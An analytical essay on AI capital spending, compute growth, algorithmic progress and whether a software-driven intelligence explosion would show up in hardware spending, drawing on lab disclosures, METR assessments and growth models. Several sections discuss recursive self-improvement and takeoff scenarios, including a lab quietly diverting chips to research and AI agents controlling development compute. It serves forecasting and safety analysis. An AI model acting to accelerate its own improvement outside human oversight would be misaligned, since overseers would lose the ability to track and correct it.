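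### Why total capex is a poor guide to training

Final training runs use very little of the world's AI compute. If OpenAI's took roughly 5% of its compute, and it had about an eighth of the world total at the end of 2025, they used

12.5% × 5% ≈ 0.6%

of the world's AI compute. OpenAI could double the size of its final runs with a change in the world total of less than 1%.

Capex and compute also grow at different rates, because capex measures what companies add each year, while labs can use everything installed so far. Compute capacity grew to 2.6 times its previous level in the year to November 2026, so about 62% of it was new. If companies spent the same amount the next year on chips that provided 35% more compute per dollar, and retired nothing, capacity would still grow by about 83% (0.62 × 1.35 ≈ 0.83).

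A lab's compute can also grow faster than the world's if the lab takes a larger share of the total. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and theirs keeps quadrupling each year while the world's keeps tripling. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if capex more than doubled every year, so total capex would become a much better guide to how much compute the labs have.

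In the interview *Dylan Patel* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026), the head of SemiAnalysis says he expects the two labs to have most of the world's compute by 2028. He also expects them to shift compute from inference to training as AI gets closer to improving itself.

A shift like that could change the pace of progress without changing capex. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose the reverse shift to slow AI down. In their example, a lab cuts capabilities research from 64% to 19% of its compute and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, even though the labs would have just as many chips.

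### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On December 4, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main driver of growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, counting both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

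For Anthropic, 10²⁶ operations is a small amount. If each of its 1.2 million H100-equivalents could do 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and achieved 30% of that on average, the daily total at the end of 2025 would have been

1.2 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

A run of 10²⁶ operations would have taken Anthropic's whole fleet of chips about three days. The company had enough chips for far larger runs, so a shortage doesn't explain why it kept most of its runs below that size.

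But the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Anthropic hasn't published a figure for each model, so outsiders can't use the disclosure to calculate how fast its algorithms are improving. Anthropic may also be atypical, since co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

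Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Compute can be this important even if training runs are small, because most R&D compute goes to other work. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Some of the figures he cites show how much a model's capabilities can change after pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

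| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predicted text almost equally well, but o1 scored much higher because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason through problems. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o, o1 or o3, but it still scored below o3.

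These gains came from compute as well as better algorithms. Reinforcement learning uses compute, and so does reasoning at length before answering. Tillman (2026) writes in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that using more compute per answer has probably sped up capability growth. Some newer models' results keep improving even when they use more compute on a task than they ever used on one in training. Extra chips can therefore improve a lab's best results without a new training run.

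OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). OpenAI's total compute was already growing about fourfold a year before then, so more chips alone are unlikely to explain such a sudden change. Better algorithms probably contributed, but OpenAI may also have moved compute into pretraining. Growth in capability scores hasn't sped up nearly as much, which makes the size of the change hard to interpret.

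### How to measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by tracking how much compute models need to reach a fixed level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed for one level of image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. It noted that this probably understated progress, because the method doesn't count the advances that first make an ability possible. Before those advances, the compute needed for that ability can be astronomically large.

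Language models are harder to compare over time, because the best ones soon get nearly everything right on any given benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

Here, s is how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose an old model was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model on the medium benchmark and a hard one. Their scores on the medium benchmark link the other two, so the method can compare the models even though neither was tested on all three.

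Researchers can measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by comparing the training compute of equally capable models from different years. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations one year would take 10²⁵ the next. Their estimate is higher than most earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

The sixfold estimate supports Kaplan's view, though how strongly depends on how fast a lab's spending grows. Algorithms would account for 64% of the growth in effective compute at a lab that doubles its spending each year, and about 52% at one that quadruples it, as Anthropic does.

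Estimates of algorithmic progress can be too high or too low. Developers often train small models on the answers of larger ones, so a small model can look efficient partly because the compute used to train the larger model isn't counted. That would make algorithmic progress look too fast, as would tuning models to familiar benchmarks. But Kaplan says public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. If those errors have grown over time, studies that rely on the estimates overstate how much of the improvement came from compute rather than algorithms.

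### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Some algorithms help only when a lab has a lot of compute, but the decomposition treats compute and algorithms as independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training small models with and without important innovations. At small scale, the innovations that the paper tested or found in other studies accounted for less than a 100-fold gain in training efficiency, whereas an earlier estimate put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold.

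Most of the difference came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with compute. After accounting for this, the paper could explain a gain of nearly 7,000-fold for developers at the frontier, while smaller developers had gained far less.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had reached the opposite conclusion, that algorithms whose benefits grow with scale contributed very little. It fitted statistical models to published results from many developers, who changed several things at once. The later paper's controlled experiments are better evidence on this point, although it had to extrapolate from small models to large ones.

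*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this dependence. In the usual model, capability C is the product of algorithm quality A and training compute T:

C = A × T

In the alternative, algorithms help only up to the level that training compute can support:

C = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 100, both formulas give 10,000. If researchers double A without extra compute, the usual formula gives 20,000, but the alternative still gives 10,000. If they then double T, both give 40,000. In the alternative model, a lab with better algorithms would need more chips to benefit from them.

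The same paper gives a reason to doubt that this dependence is permanent. Labs expected to have more compute every year, so they had an incentive to look for algorithms that work best at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different ones.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks scale dependence distorts current estimates of algorithmic progress only slightly. In his invented example, a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would take 10²⁶ operations, so the lab reports a gain of about 3.3 times. But at the 2025 scale, the new algorithms only match the old ones using 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the gain without extra compute is 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that labs make these comparisons every few months,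 so compute grows less between them and the distortion is smaller. He wants labs to publish the data that would settle the question.

His argument is about measuring the gains, but labs also need compute to discover them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that an innovation that matters at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test. Researchers may therefore not recognize it without an expensive experiment, so compute shortages could slow the search for better algorithms too.

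This would make spending more important than the decomposition suggests. In the first example, spending and cheaper hardware together provided 36% of the growth in effective compute. Suppose half of the algorithmic gain, on the log scale, also depended on having more compute each year. Without growth in compute, algorithms would then improve about 2.4-fold a year instead of sixfold, and 68% of the growth in effective compute would disappear. Nobody knows the true fraction, which matters more for forecasting than the exact growth rate of capex.

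### What capex can forecast

Analysts can use capital spending and chip orders to forecast the world's total AI compute one to two years ahead, because most of the chips for that period are already on order. Forecasts for a single lab are less reliable, since its share of the total can change quickly.

Over longer periods, construction times matter more. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. But it thought labs could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by taking compute from other uses. Anthropic's three-day runs suggest that some labs still have plenty of room to do this, so a slowdown in capital spending might not affect training runs for some time.

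Most of the error in a capability forecast comes from uncertainty about how fast algorithms will improve. The table below assumes that an analyst knows exactly how fast spending and compute per dollar will grow (2 × 1.35 = 2.7 times a year) but not whether algorithms will improve threefold or tenfold. Threefold is close to older estimates for language models, and Davidson has heard rumors of tenfold.

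| Years ahead | Growth in effective compute | High estimate ÷ low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 to 27 times | 3.3 |
| 2 | 66 to 730 times | 11 |
| 3 | 530 to 20,000 times | 37 |

By comparison, overestimating the first year's spending by 20% would make that year's forecast only 20% too high. Past algorithmic progress is also an uncertain guide to the future rate, because AI now helps with the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they were before late 2025.

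Effective compute doesn't reliably predict a model's abilities. An analyst who knew the pretraining loss of GPT-4.5 and o3 in advance would have wrongly expected GPT-4.5 to be more capable. Analysts can therefore use capex to forecast that leading labs will have two to four times as much compute in a year, and that their models will probably be better. Predicting when models will gain a particular ability, such as doing AI research without human help, requires other evidence.

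## Would a software-driven intelligence explosion show up in hardware spending?

A software-driven intelligence explosion could be well under way before it changed capital spending. Accelerators ordered at the start would take most of a year to arrive, while a lab could reassign its existing chips to research within days. Outsiders would have to look for the explosion in prices and in how labs use their compute. Researchers disagree about whether such an explosion is possible, mainly because they disagree about how much AI research depends on compute.

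### When the loop speeds up

In a software intelligence explosion, better software lets the same chips do more research, which improves the software again. But ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. Growth models combine these two forces in one equation:

growth rate of software = k × R^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the quality of the software, R is the amount of research labor and k is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth therefore accelerates if

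r = λ ÷ β > 1

r is the number of times software quality doubles when total research input doubles. If r is above 1, each round of improvement provides more than enough research input to produce the next, whereas progress slows down if r is below 1.

*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) uses values of 0.825, from the chess program Stockfish, and about 1.3, from other software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates 1.07 for AI, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. The table shows what these values would mean if the first doubling took six months, AI did all the research without duplicating any of it, and nothing else ran short.

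| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.825 | 23 months | 10.6 years |
| 1.07 | 4 months | 4.1 years |
| 1.3 | 6 weeks | 2.7 years |
| 2.52 | 4 days | 1.4 years |

An explosion can be slow even above the threshold. At 1.07, each doubling takes only about 4% less time than the one before. The speed also depends on how long the first doubling takes. If automating research cut it from six months to one month, every time in the table would be one-sixth as long.

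Tadepalli gets 1.07 by dividing the growth in efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) by the growth in research staff at leading labs (about 2.4-fold a year), both on a log scale:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Small changes in the first number can move the result above or below the threshold. Ho and colleagues found a sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency, which would give a result of about 2.1. But Tadepalli mainly uses the cost of running models, because that determines how many AI researchers a lab can run on its chips.

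Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must keep taking over a larger share of research tasks, because even a million copies of a weak model can't do a task that the model can't do at all. This condition looks easier to meet. The estimate is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, where 1 is again the threshold. It is based mostly on the length of the tasks that models can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

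Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That figure mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency will improve. An explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but happened 85% of the time in the fastest fifth. The model also counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments, and the main objection is about that omission.

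### The compute bottleneck

Skeptics argue that labs have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. If the number of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers would soon be waiting for the same machines. Economists can express this with a constant-elasticity production function, in which the speed of research Y depends on compute K and labor L:

Y = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Compute and labor both start at 1 and have equal weight. The parameter ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is below 0 and labor becomes unlimited, L^ρ shrinks to zero. With compute still at 1, research can't go faster than

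(½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

The limit is 2 when ρ is −1 and 32 (2⁵) when ρ is −0.2. The other columns show the effect of smaller increases in labor.

| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

Estimates for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, and one for American manufacturing is about −0.4. If AI research resembled manufacturing, its speed on today's chips would always stay less than six times what it is now. Once research neared that limit, progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find.

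Tom Davidson answers this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Studies of ρ usually cover periods in which the ratio of labor to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because industries find new methods that suit the labor and capital they have. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could find such methods in weeks. But a formula that is unreliable so far outside its data could be wrong in either direction, so his reply is a reason to doubt the skeptics' estimates, not evidence for higher ones.

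The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI would progress six times faster if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best. The survey was small and its question hypothetical, though, and brilliant researchers would still have to run their experiments. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, makes this point about AI coding tools, which let a team prepare a test in hours but don't shorten its wait for a cluster.

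Davidson's next reply is harder to dismiss. Researchers need experiments, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many. Skeptics answer that the important experiments are close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. Davidson points out that progress didn't slow over the previous decade, even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute.

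That history isn't decisive either. The number of researchers rose steeply over the same period and may have made up for the lost experiments. As the previous section explained, some innovations also show their full value only at large scale, so small experiments may miss them.

### What the labs' own choices suggest

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure directly how easily AI labs can substitute compute for researchers. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If the substitution is easy, labs should have bought far more compute per employee. The paper uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

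The results depend on what counts as an input. With raw compute, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which supports Davidson because any value above 1 means there is no ceiling. With the number of near-frontier experiments, it is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The second result is weaker than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They then controlled for training compute when explaining the ratio of research compute to staff, so the control is almost the same series as the ratio's numerator. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio of research to training compute changed over time. The first result relies on the same assumption, but less heavily.

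Limited compute can also prevent an explosion without imposing a hard ceiling. At a ρ of 0 with equal weights, doubling labor speeds up research by a factor of only about 1.41. Whitfill and Wu's conditions then imply that r must exceed 2, which is near the top of Tadepalli's range, rather than 1. If better algorithms also multiply the number of useful experiments, as Davidson argues, the threshold falls back to 1. The dispute over how much researchers can learn from small experiments therefore matters even if there is no hard ceiling.

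The reply Davidson ranks highest is that labs need only one route to better AI that doesn't use much compute, whereas the formula assumes that research is limited by its scarcest input. Labs might design better experiments, improve the tools around a model, or learn more from small tests. Davidson also finds a maximum speed below 10 implausible, based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. This is why the Forethought note puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. Davidson admits that a skeptic can reject that intuition.

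Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will rise 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. That threshold is demanding, since it requires a doubling every three weeks. A 1,000-fold rise over two years wouldn't meet it but would still be a takeoff in the sense used here.

### Months against years

The table compares how quickly companies could respond if a lab found that its AI systems had started to improve themselves rapidly.

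| Response | Delay | Where outsiders might notice it |
|---|---|---|
| The lab moves chips from customers to research | Hours to days | Usage limits, slower service, higher prices |
| It rents accelerators that are already running | Days to weeks | Rental prices |
| It signs contracts for later capacity | Weeks to months | Commitments in quarterly accounts |
| Suppliers deliver additional accelerators | 8–10 months, longer in a shortage | Shipments and capex |
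| Builders finish new sites and chip factories | 2–4 years | Construction and power use |

Suppose an intelligence explosion began on January 1 and lasted six months. Companies would report their first-quarter capex in late April, two thirds of the way through, and most of that spending would be for machines they had ordered the year before. Accelerators ordered on the first day would arrive in the autumn, after the explosion had ended.

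A slower explosion would leave more evidence in capital spending. If r is 1.07 and the first doubling takes six months, a 1,000-fold gain takes four years, which is long enough for a lab to order chips, receive them and order more. Capex could therefore rise during the explosion. But the stock of hardware would then be growing too, and analysts would struggle to tell how much of AI's improvement came from software and how much from the added chips.

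AI could also speed up hardware research. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, growth eventually explodes if

0.5 × f(other R&D) + f(production) + f(software research) + 5 × f(hardware research) > 1

where each f is the share of that work AI has taken over. The weight on hardware is large because research has historically improved chips so much. Automating a little over a fifth of hardware research would be enough by itself, while automating software research alone would barely reach the threshold even at 100%. The condition says nothing about speed, though, and improvements in chips have to pass through factories. That kind of explosion would be slower and much easier to see in capex.

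Even an intelligence explosion driven purely by software would probably raise hardware spending eventually. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that rapid technological progress will lead to an "industrial explosion", a sustained speed-up in the growth of factories and other physical industry. Capex would then be good evidence of the software explosion, but only after it had happened.

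### What it might look like from outside

A lab in this position would have reason to outbid other customers for chips, even if compute were a severe bottleneck. Suppose AI labor rises 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed. Under the constant-elasticity formula, one more chip for experiments would then add about 17 times as much research as it did before if ρ is −0.2, and about four times as much if ρ is −1, the more severe bottleneck.

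The value of a chip that runs AI researchers could be higher still. If one accelerator could do the work of a researcher who costs $1 million a year, the lab could pay up to

$1,000,000 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $114 an hour

and still break even. A B300 rented for $10.85 at the end of November 2026. The value of each additional AI researcher would fall as the lab ran more of them, but the first ones could justify orders at almost any price.

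To pay for more computing power, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to persuade the investors and lenders they depend on that the situation had changed. A lab might also prefer to keep quiet, since a sudden bid for every available cluster would alert its rivals and perhaps the government. Its cheapest and quietest option would be to divert chips it already rents away from serving customers.

None of these traces is good evidence on its own, because an ordinary shortage produces all of them. In 2026, labs limited their products and chip rental prices rose while customers were using far more AI. Stronger evidence would be rental prices rising while the leading labs' sales and customer token counts stall, with no sign that customers have lost interest. An outage or a failed product could also cause a stall, but it would tend to free up chips and lower rental prices.

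Autumn 2026 doesn't fit that pattern well. Google's customer token count and Anthropic's revenue each rose about 45% in the third quarter. OpenAI's revenue leveled off later, but several rental prices were falling by then.

### More efficient AI and the demand for chips

Better software lowers the number of chips each task needs, but it can also raise the number of tasks people want done. If each task needs one Ath as much compute, and its cost falls in proportion, the demand for compute changes by a factor of

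A^(ε − 1)

where ε is the percentage rise in tasks for each 1% fall in cost. Take a tenfold gain in efficiency. If ε is 1.5, customers want about 3.2 times as much compute as before. If it is 0.5, they want less than a third as much.

In January 2025, investors had to guess which case applied. The month before, DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost only about $5.6 million. On January 20 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company at the time. Many investors seem to have concluded that labs would need far fewer chips.

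Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued the opposite, citing the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient.

The hyperscalers did not treat the crash as a reason to spend less. Within two weeks of it, Alphabet announced a capex plan of $75 billion for 2025 and Amazon one of about $100 billion. Meta kept its plan of $60 billion to $65 billion. Alphabet ended up spending $91 billion, Amazon $132 billion and Meta $72 billion, all more than planned. Nvidia's shares set a new record in June.

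The investors who sold were wrong about the next year's demand for chips, but the episode is weaker evidence for the Jevons paradox than people often claim. The companies might have spent even more without DeepSeek, and H100 rental prices kept falling until October 2025, though growing supply explains much of that. The market also overreacted to the news, since the $5.6 million figure excluded research, earlier experiments and staff, and training costs were already falling sharply each year.

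Demand would have far more trouble keeping up with efficiency gains in an actual explosion, because it takes time to respond. If efficiency rose tenfold in a month, few customers could find ten times as much work for AI by the next month. Chip rents might fall at first, even though an analyst watching for an explosion would expect them to rise. Whether they fell would depend largely on whether labs used the spare chips for research. A lab that expected more research to improve its models would have no reason to leave chips idle, since each one would have become more valuable to it.

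A fall in Nvidia's share price would be almost useless as evidence for or against a software-driven intelligence explosion. Investors sold the stock in January 2025 because software had improved, and they might do the same early in an explosion.

### Has the loop begun?

The best public evidence comes from METR, a research group whose staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95% range 1.5 to 2.8).

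METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, so this is an early version of the feedback loop.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis. The speed-up is only 1.4 times when models from all developers are included, perhaps because earlier scores understated the abilities of Anthropic's models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on the cause.

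If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps:

1. Training compute is growing at its old rate, so algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If they provided 52% to 64% of earlier growth, as in the previous section's examples, they must now improve 2.6 to 2.9 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
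2. Better algorithms need compute for experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally and ρ is 0, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labor, perhaps ten times as much.

Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure, but people often misjudge their own productivity. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24, from which Kwa (2026) concludes only that coding agents have made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree even with that.

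A doubling also can't settle the argument about compute bottlenecks. With ten times the labor, research goes 1.8 to 3.2 times as fast across the values of ρ in the earlier table. The skeptics' and optimists' predictions differ widely only once AI labor has grown hundreds or thousands of times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding is redacted.

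Anthropic's threshold for this kind of acceleration is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in its amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed from current ones.

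Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October, around the release of its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

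At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI agents already control part of the compute Google uses to develop new Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*.

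Both statements can be true. DeepMind released several stronger models after the October report, and AI can contribute a lot to progress without progress speeding up overall, if other sources of improvement have slowed. An interview is also much weaker evidence than a measured index, especially when companies use "recursive self-improvement" so loosely. For now, the measured evidence of acceleration comes mostly from one lab.

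### Could anyone have read this from capex?

Capital spending would have been a misleading guide to which company's progress was accelerating. Alphabet's capital spending rose by about 115% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but its AI lab, DeepMind, reported steady progress. METR found the acceleration at Anthropic, which rents most of its hardware from Amazon, Google and others.

Total spending rose sharply while Anthropic's progress sped up, so an analyst who inferred an acceleration from the hyperscalers' budgets would have been right by luck. Even people who tracked the models could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the scores of public models fit a steady trend with a single jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

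Spending on research compute might have been more informative. METR rules out faster growth in training compute, but labs use most of their research compute for experiments. Tadepalli argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that research compute played a large part in the acceleration. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's spending on R&D compute ran at nearly three times its 2025 rate, while the share of its compute that served customers fell.

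We would expect that shift towards research early in an intelligence explosion, but a lab preparing a large new model would make the same shift. Outsiders learned of it only because Anthropic had to file accounts to sell shares. METR had planned to check a related figure, the split of Anthropic's compute between improving capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway.

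## How did earlier forecasts of spending turn out?

Most forecasts of AI spending for specific dates were too low, including two from people who expected a takeoff. Their forecasts of AI's abilities are harder to judge, and the deadline for the boldest is the end of 2027.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave yearly figures for investment, power and chips in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates the chips and spending behind that scenario. Epoch AI argued the same year that construction times would soon slow the growth of compute.

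Two warnings about revenue also date from June 2024. David Cahn, an investor, wrote *AI's $600B Question* (2024) for Sequoia Capital. Jim Covello, head of stock research at Goldman Sachs, expressed his doubts in an interview for the bank's report *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024).

| Forecast | Money | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Too low: $500 billion of AI investment in 2026, about half the actual amount | Undecided: AI able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027 |
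| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Too low: $600 billion in 2026 | Behind schedule, at about two thirds of the forecast pace in 2025 and somewhat closer since |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Wrong so far: OpenAI's compute spending has sped up | Wrong so far: progress hasn't slowed, though neither has compute |
| Cahn, June 2024 | Right that revenue would trail spending, wrong that demand for Nvidia's chips was near its last surge | Undecided: a long road to human-level AI |
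| Covello, June 2024 | Right that companies would keep spending | Wrong: he said AI wasn't designed to solve complex problems |
| Analysts' consensus, 2024–2026 | Too low every year, by 23% to 30% | No forecast |

Goldman Sachs puts actual AI investment in 2026 at 0.9% of world output, or around $1 trillion. Other definitions of AI investment give lower totals. But even if a quarter of the roughly $800 billion that the five big American companies are spending has nothing to do with AI, the remaining $600 billion or so matches the *AI 2027* figure without counting China or the neoclouds.

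### Aschenbrenner's path to 2030

Aschenbrenner assumed that AI investment would roughly double every year and that the largest training cluster would grow about threefold.

| | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI investment | $150 billion | $500 billion | $2 trillion | $8 trillion |
| AI chips shipped, in H100-equivalents | 5–10 million | Tens of millions | 100 million | Hundreds of millions |
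| AI's power use, compared with US electricity production | 1–2% | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| Power of the largest training cluster | 100 MW | 1 GW | 10 GW | 100 GW |

His chip and power figures for 2026 were closer than his figure for investment. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's share implies that the world had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Growth of 2.6-fold would bring the total to about 35 million by the end of 2026, which means companies would add roughly 20 million that year. At about a million per gigawatt, the earlier estimate for a site full of GB200s, 35 million would draw up to 34 GW, or 7% of average US electricity production. Chips seldom draw their maximum all year, so his figure of 5% looks about right.

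He also argued that natural gas could power these sites quickly. Dubach writes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Meta later ordered ten gas plants for its planned Hyperion data center in Louisiana.

Revenue has grown more slowly than Aschenbrenner expected. OpenAI's annualized revenue had doubled in six months, to $2 billion in February 2024, and he extended that trend to $100 billion at a large technology company by mid-2026. OpenAI's revenue has instead doubled about every seven months, which put it at $50 billion after 33 months rather than about $90 billion. Anthropic came closer to the $100 billion forecast, with $81 billion at the end of October. Aschenbrenner thought revenue from each round of chips would persuade companies to pay for the next, but companies spent twice as much as he forecast even though their revenue was lower than he forecast.

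His main claim about capability was that AI could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. With a year left, AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, but it still needs human help with the most important parts of training. He also thought this level of AI would probably need a cluster costing $100 billion or less, so his forecast did not depend on the trillion-dollar cluster in his title.

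### How *AI 2027* has done

Dean built the compute forecast from the supply chain. He expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and chip production to grow 1.65 times, with packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks. Multiplying the two rates gives compute growth of about 2.25 times a year.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World AI data center spending, 2026 | $600 billion | Around $1 trillion for all AI investment |
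| World AI compute, end of 2026 | 40 million H100-equivalents | About 35 million |
| Leading lab's compute bill, 2026 | $40 billion | About $50 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading lab's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $55 billion | $81 billion in October (Anthropic) |
| Speed-up of AI research due to AI, end of 2026 | 1.9 times | Perhaps 1.7 times (Anthropic) |

The world spent more than Dean forecast but got slightly less compute. His figures for 2026 imply a cost of $24,000 for each H100-equivalent that companies add, while the GB200 site in the earlier estimate costs about $43,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building. Someone who checked only the spending would conclude that the buildout was well ahead of the scenario.

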